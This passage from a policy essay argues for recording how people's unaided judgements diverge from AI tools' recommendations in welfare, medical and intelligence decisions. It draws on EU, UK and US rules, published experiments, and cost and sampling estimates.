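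The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify who checked it. But they are checking a match the system proposed, so they don't reach their answers unaided. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

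Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign competent overseers and keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Six months may be too short to find out whether the human or the system was right. The bail trial in Dane County followed people for two years, and the British mammography study counted cancers over 39 months.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* explains that Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The disability claimant could argue that an honest account of the AI's role has to mention that the AI changed the caseworker's mind. That is an inference from the wording, and a court might not accept it. The right covers only the stand-alone uses, so a patient whose scan was read with an AI medical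 device would not usually have it.

The Act may slightly favour tools that let people decide first. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists an exemption from the high-risk class for systems that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A tool that compares a caseworker's finished decision with past ones might qualify, unless it profiles individuals. Having a person involved is not enough, according to the law firm Freshfields, which reports that the Commission's draft guidelines classify systems by their intended purpose. A comparison tool that did qualify would also be exempt from the logging duty.

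The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. The amendment itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

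Britain relies more on guidance. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, describes six kinds of explanation, including the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it and what data went into it. The ICO's separate guidance on AI and data protection advises organisations to analyse how often, and why, human reviewers accept or reject the AI's output, which is closer to measuring divergence. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they really assessed the cases, the law may treat the decisions as fully automated. Parliament changed the rules on automated decisions in 2025, so parts of both documents may be out of date.

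US intelligence agencies have a longer tradition of reporting disagreement. Federal law requires the Director of National Intelligence to bring differences in analytic judgement to policymakers' attention, and national estimates can include dissents from named agencies. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau said it saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. These dissents describe disagreements between groups of people, so a reader would not learn from them whether an analyst had disagreed with a machine.

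Intelligence Community Directive 203, which grew out of the intelligence failures over Iraq, requires analysts to explain uncertainty and consider alternative hypotheses. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, says the directive does not explicitly address technology. McMahon proposes requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The requirement would make clear who is responsible for a conclusion, but analysts could meet it without recording what they thought before they saw the AI's answer.

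British proposals focus on what decision-makers need to know. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) recommends standard wording for AI's limitations, with technical details available on request. Officials in the study were more willing to trust AI findings when sources that did not use AI supported them. That is sensible only if the sources are independent. An analyst who has already read the AI's summary adds little support by agreeing with it. This is a reason to record what evidence the analyst and the AI each had and the order in which they received it.

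A regulator could also loosen oversight in stages, so that doctors check less as an AI system treats more patients. For example, if an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, a doctor could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

The first stage can rule out only a fairly high rate of serious mistakes. An AI that made one for 3% of patients would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 100 patients without any. A clean record over 500 patients would rule out rates above about 0.6% with the same confidence. These figures assume that the physician notices every mistake. But the physician may be inclined to accept a prescription the AI has already chosen, so the reviews would be more informative if the physician sometimes wrote a prescription before seeing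 the AI's.

None of these EU, British or US rules requires a side-by-side record of a person's unaided view, the AI's output and the final decision. The FDA's guidance on radiology software recommends comparing readers with and without the device, but the manufacturer does this before the device goes on sale, so the comparison does not show how doctors at a particular hospital use it.

### Does human oversight change anything?

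*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites legal scholar Ben Green's count of more than forty US government policies that require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or some other human involvement in them. It criticises lawmakers who "slap a human in it" without deciding what that person is for, and argues that the law should regulate the person and the machine as one system. Doing so requires evidence about how the two affect each other, which final decisions alone do not provide.

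Two invented offices, each with 1,000 cases, show what would be missing.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| First view matched the AI | 940 | 750 |
| First view differed, and the official switched to the AI's answer | 10 | 200 |
| First view differed, and the official kept it | 50 | 50 |

Both offices overrode the AI 50 times, so their override logs would look the same, even though the AI changed almost nothing in Office A and one decision in five in Office B. The table does not show which office makes better decisions, since Office B's 200 changes could be corrections or new mistakes, but an auditor would know which 200 cases to check. This is probably the best argument for recording unaided views, though it is an inference from how the two kinds of record work.

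The information that current rules require does not seem to influence people much. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who heard that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while people who heard that it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi) cites a study of the warnings that Wisconsin's supreme court requires for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The warnings had no significant effect on participants' decisions.

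A more accurate AI can also make oversight worse. Buijsman describes a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, and spent less time on each candidate. An employer that monitored only the AI's accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the recruiters' worse performance.

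A record of disagreement is more useful for some human roles than others. Crootof and colleagues distinguish several reasons to involve a person, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting people's dignity, being accountable and slowing a process down. If the person is there to correct errors, a record of their first views and any switches is directly relevant. If the person is there because a claimant has a right to be heard by a human, an official who always agrees with the AI may still fulfil that role, provided they listen.

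### Finding errors and contesting decisions

Appeals can reveal faults in a system. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) advises agencies to monitor how many people challenge decisions and why, because a high rate may mean the system needs redesigning. It also points out that people on low incomes find it especially hard to appeal, since many cannot afford a lawyer or time off work.

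Disagreements between caseworkers and the tool would complement appeals as a warning sign, because they do not depend on anyone complaining. If caseworkers' first views started to differ from the tool's on one region's claims, the agency could investigate before any of those claimants appealed. A record of disagreements would also reveal mistakes in the claimant's favour, which nobody appeals. Again, this is an inference, and disagreements would not reveal mistakes that the caseworkers and the tool share.

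Landau and colleagues argue that an explanation is necessary for the individual but not enough. People also need to be told that an automated system contributed to the decision, with enough detail to know what evidence to present. The system must also be able to reproduce its decision when someone challenges it. This is difficult for language models whose answers vary from run to run. Storing the original output, as the duty would require, is a partial substitute for reproducing it.

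Landau and colleagues also insist that software must not replace the criteria set by law. If the legal test is "medical necessity", a claimant must be able to show it with evidence the tool never considered. A record of the information the caseworker and the tool each had would make such evidence easier to identify.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. In Buijsman's summary, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need to know how a system of rules works so that they can plan around it and hold someone to account when it goes wrong.

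The caseworker's first view could help with the second of these, because it shows that a trained official who had read the file thought the claim should succeed. It would not prove the refusal was wrong. The caseworker may have overlooked something that the tool pointed out, or may be inconsistent and would have refused the same claim on another day. A tribunal would therefore need to know why the caseworker changed their mind.

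### Keeping a human baseline

Once staff see AI output in every case, an organisation stops learning how well they would decide without it, so it can no longer tell whether the AI is helping, even if it has good data on final decisions. If staff and the AI agree more each year, the organisation may also conclude that the AI is improving when staff are just following it more often.

Retraining the tool on caseworkers' decisions that it influenced can contaminate the tool as well, because it would partly be learning from its own output. Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk of such feedback loops. Caseworkers' unaided views would give developers some labels that the tool had not influenced. The Act does not mention that remedy, so this too is an inference.

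### Cost, delay and too many alerts

Recording an unaided view takes time, because the person has to do the whole analysis before getting any help. Suppose an office decides 20,000 claims a year. A claim takes 20 minutes without AI and 12 minutes with it, so the tool saves about 2,670 hours a year. If caseworkers have to reach their own conclusion first and then compare it with the tool's, each claim takes 23 minutes, and the office spends 1,000 more hours a year than it would without the tool.

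The extra time might be worth it if it produced much better decisions, but the trials of such tools give little reason to expect that in every field. In some arrangements, a duty covering every case would remove the automation, because a person would have to give a view on each one. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. The insurer regularly checks only some of the automatic payments.

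Alerts are a different problem, because people start to ignore them if there are too many. In the German breast-screening study, the software alerted radiologists for about one woman in 117, and they still rejected more than half of the alerts. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, an alert for every disagreement would interrupt the radiologist 230 times.

The law could require a record of every disagreement without requiring an alert for each one. A hospital could limit alerts to the kinds of disagreement in which the AI has usually been right at that hospital, and leave the rest for auditors. It would have to keep checking some of the disagreements that don't trigger alerts, or it would never find out if that pattern changed.

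### Overruling a more accurate AI

If the AI is usually right, drawing attention to disagreements could lead people to reject good advice. Buijsman describes an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, then saw the answer of an AI that was 86% accurate. When their answer differed from the AI's, people kept their own 72% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with the AI, compared with 55.5% in a group without it.

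Buijsman attributes the lack of improvement to people sticking to their first answers, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If the two groups were initially equally good and errors were unrelated, adopting the AI's answer in a random 28% of disagreements should have raised accuracy by 8 or 9 points. Either people switched mainly when the AI was wrong, or the AI did worse than 86% on the reviews they saw. The experiment is still a warning that showing people a more accurate answer does not guarantee that they will benefit.

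Some philosophers would object to the duty on more general grounds. Alex John London argues that medical AI should be judged by its accuracy, because doctors often cannot explain why their own treatments work and because choosing an explainable but less accurate system can harm patients. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque system if it is reliable. Maya Krishnan argues that people can detect discrimination from a system's results without understanding how it works.

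Buijsman replies that the outcome depends on the system's users as well as its accuracy, and that they may rely on it too much or too little. All three objections are also mainly about requiring explanations. A record of divergence does not require anyone to explain the AI, and it would provide evidence about results, which these critics consider most important. They could therefore support the record and still oppose letting people overrule a system that the record shows to be more accurate.

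The record could also discourage good overrides. Solove and Matsumi warn that colleagues and managers will tend to be suspicious of departures from an algorithm and demand extensive justification, which pressures people to comply. A rule that requires a reason only for overrides adds to that pressure, because following the AI takes no extra work. Requiring a short reason whenever the person's first view differs from the AI's answer, whichever one they choose, would be fairer. The caseworker who switched from approval to refusal would then have to explain the switch.

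### Evidence for a lawsuit

Recorded disagreements could expose people to lawsuits. If a doctor rejects an AI's warning and the patient turns out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer will have a record that the doctor saw the warning and dismissed it. The record will also show if the doctor abandoned a correct first view because the AI disagreed. A cautious doctor might therefore follow the AI every time, or record a first view vague enough to fit any outcome.

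Legal protection could make people more candid. Under US law, some of the safety reports that hospitals share with specialist organisations can't be used in most lawsuits, so that staff will report mistakes. A similar rule could cover divergence records that hospitals collect for research and audit.

But such protection conflicts with the aim of helping people contest decisions, because the disability claimant needs the same record that the caseworker would want to keep private. One compromise would be to give claimants the record of their own case, but bar managers and courts from using an official's overall rate of disagreement with the AI against that official. Officials could still be questioned about particular decisions. An agency could offer different levels of protection to different offices to test how much officials need before they record their views honestly.

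### Can the record be trusted?

The reasons in the record may be inaccurate, because people and language models often misdescribe why they reached an answer. Explanations of AI output have also not reliably helped users. Buijsman cites several experiments in which people's decisions improved little or not at all when they were shown which features had influenced a model. In a few studies, explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check helped more.

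This is a good reason not to make a divergence duty depend on explanations. Software can record the first view, the AI's output, the evidence and the final decision as they happen. An auditor can treat the stated reasons as suggestions about what to investigate. If caseworkers often write that they switched because the tool had found a missing document, the auditor can check whether a document was missing.

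The unaided view may be less reliable than it looks. Caseworkers may answer carelessly because they know they will get a second chance, or try to guess what the tool will recommend to avoid a disagreement. In some fields, a completely unaided view may no longer exist. McMahon points out that analysts may not know when AI has processed the information they rely on. An intelligence analyst could record a view before opening the chatbot and still have based it on documents that AI had selected and translated. The record would have to include any known earlier AI help.

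If caseworkers rarely assess claims without AI, their unaided assessments will probably become less accurate, and the AI will look better by comparison than it would have against the staff of ten years earlier. Unaided assessments would then be a weaker benchmark for the AI, but they would become more useful for checking whether staff can still take over when the system fails, which an organisation that relies on them to do so needs to know. Regularly assessing claims before seeing the AI's output would also give staff practice, though it is unclear how much they would need.

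Buijsman prefers to avoid the problem by giving people and AI different jobs. In one example, an AI tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and tests to help doctors choose between them, but does not tell them whether the patient has it. The doctor can then use the test results to explain the diagnosis without referring to the AI. In another, a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, and the woman moved to the next stage if either flagged it.

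The Swedish design records divergence automatically, because neither reader sees the other's answer first. The sepsis tool does not, because the doctor and the AI answer different questions, so there would be little to compare side by side. A duty to show divergences should therefore apply mainly to tools that give a recommendation on the same decision the person has to make. Buijsman thinks organisations should avoid these tools for high-stakes decisions.

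### Checking a sample of cases

Most of the extra work is in collecting caseworkers' unaided views, so an organisation could log the AI's output and the final decision in every case but collect unaided views only in a random sample. If the office with 20,000 claims sampled 400, it would spend about 73 extra hours a year. If the caseworker's unaided view differed from the tool's output in 20% of the sample, the 95% confidence interval for all claims would run from about 16% to 24%. That is precise enough for a regulator to tell whether the office is more like Office A or Office B.

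The sample would give much less precise estimates for small groups. If 5% of claimants belonged to a particular ethnic minority, the sample would include only about 20 of them, and the same 20% rate would have an interval of roughly 8% to 42%. The office could sample a larger share of that group's claims, then give each one less weight when calculating the overall rate.

The sample could also miss rare mistakes. A tool that made a serious error on one claim in 500 would affect about 40 people a year, but there is a 45% chance that none of their claims would be among the 400 sampled. Sampling can therefore only supplement complaints and investigations of known failures. Caseworkers might also take more care than usual on sampled claims, which they would recognize because the tool's answer would be missing from the screen. If the office kept records from before it introduced the tool, it could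 estimate this effect by comparing caseworkers' unaided views with the decisions the same caseworkers made then.

Caseworkers in the sample should still see the tool's recommendation before making the final decision. Otherwise, the office would withhold potentially useful advice from the caseworkers deciding 400 claims, just to measure it. Withholding advice is easier to justify in a trial that an ethics committee has approved than as a permanent legal requirement.

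A sample leaves out most of the people who might want to appeal. For them, the office could get an independent view later by giving the appeal to a reviewer who reads the same file and records a conclusion before seeing the tool's recommendation or the caseworker's decision. Every claimant who appealed would then get a human assessment that the tool's recommendation had not influenced, though this would not reveal what the first caseworker originally thought. The office would pay for these reviews only in contested cases.
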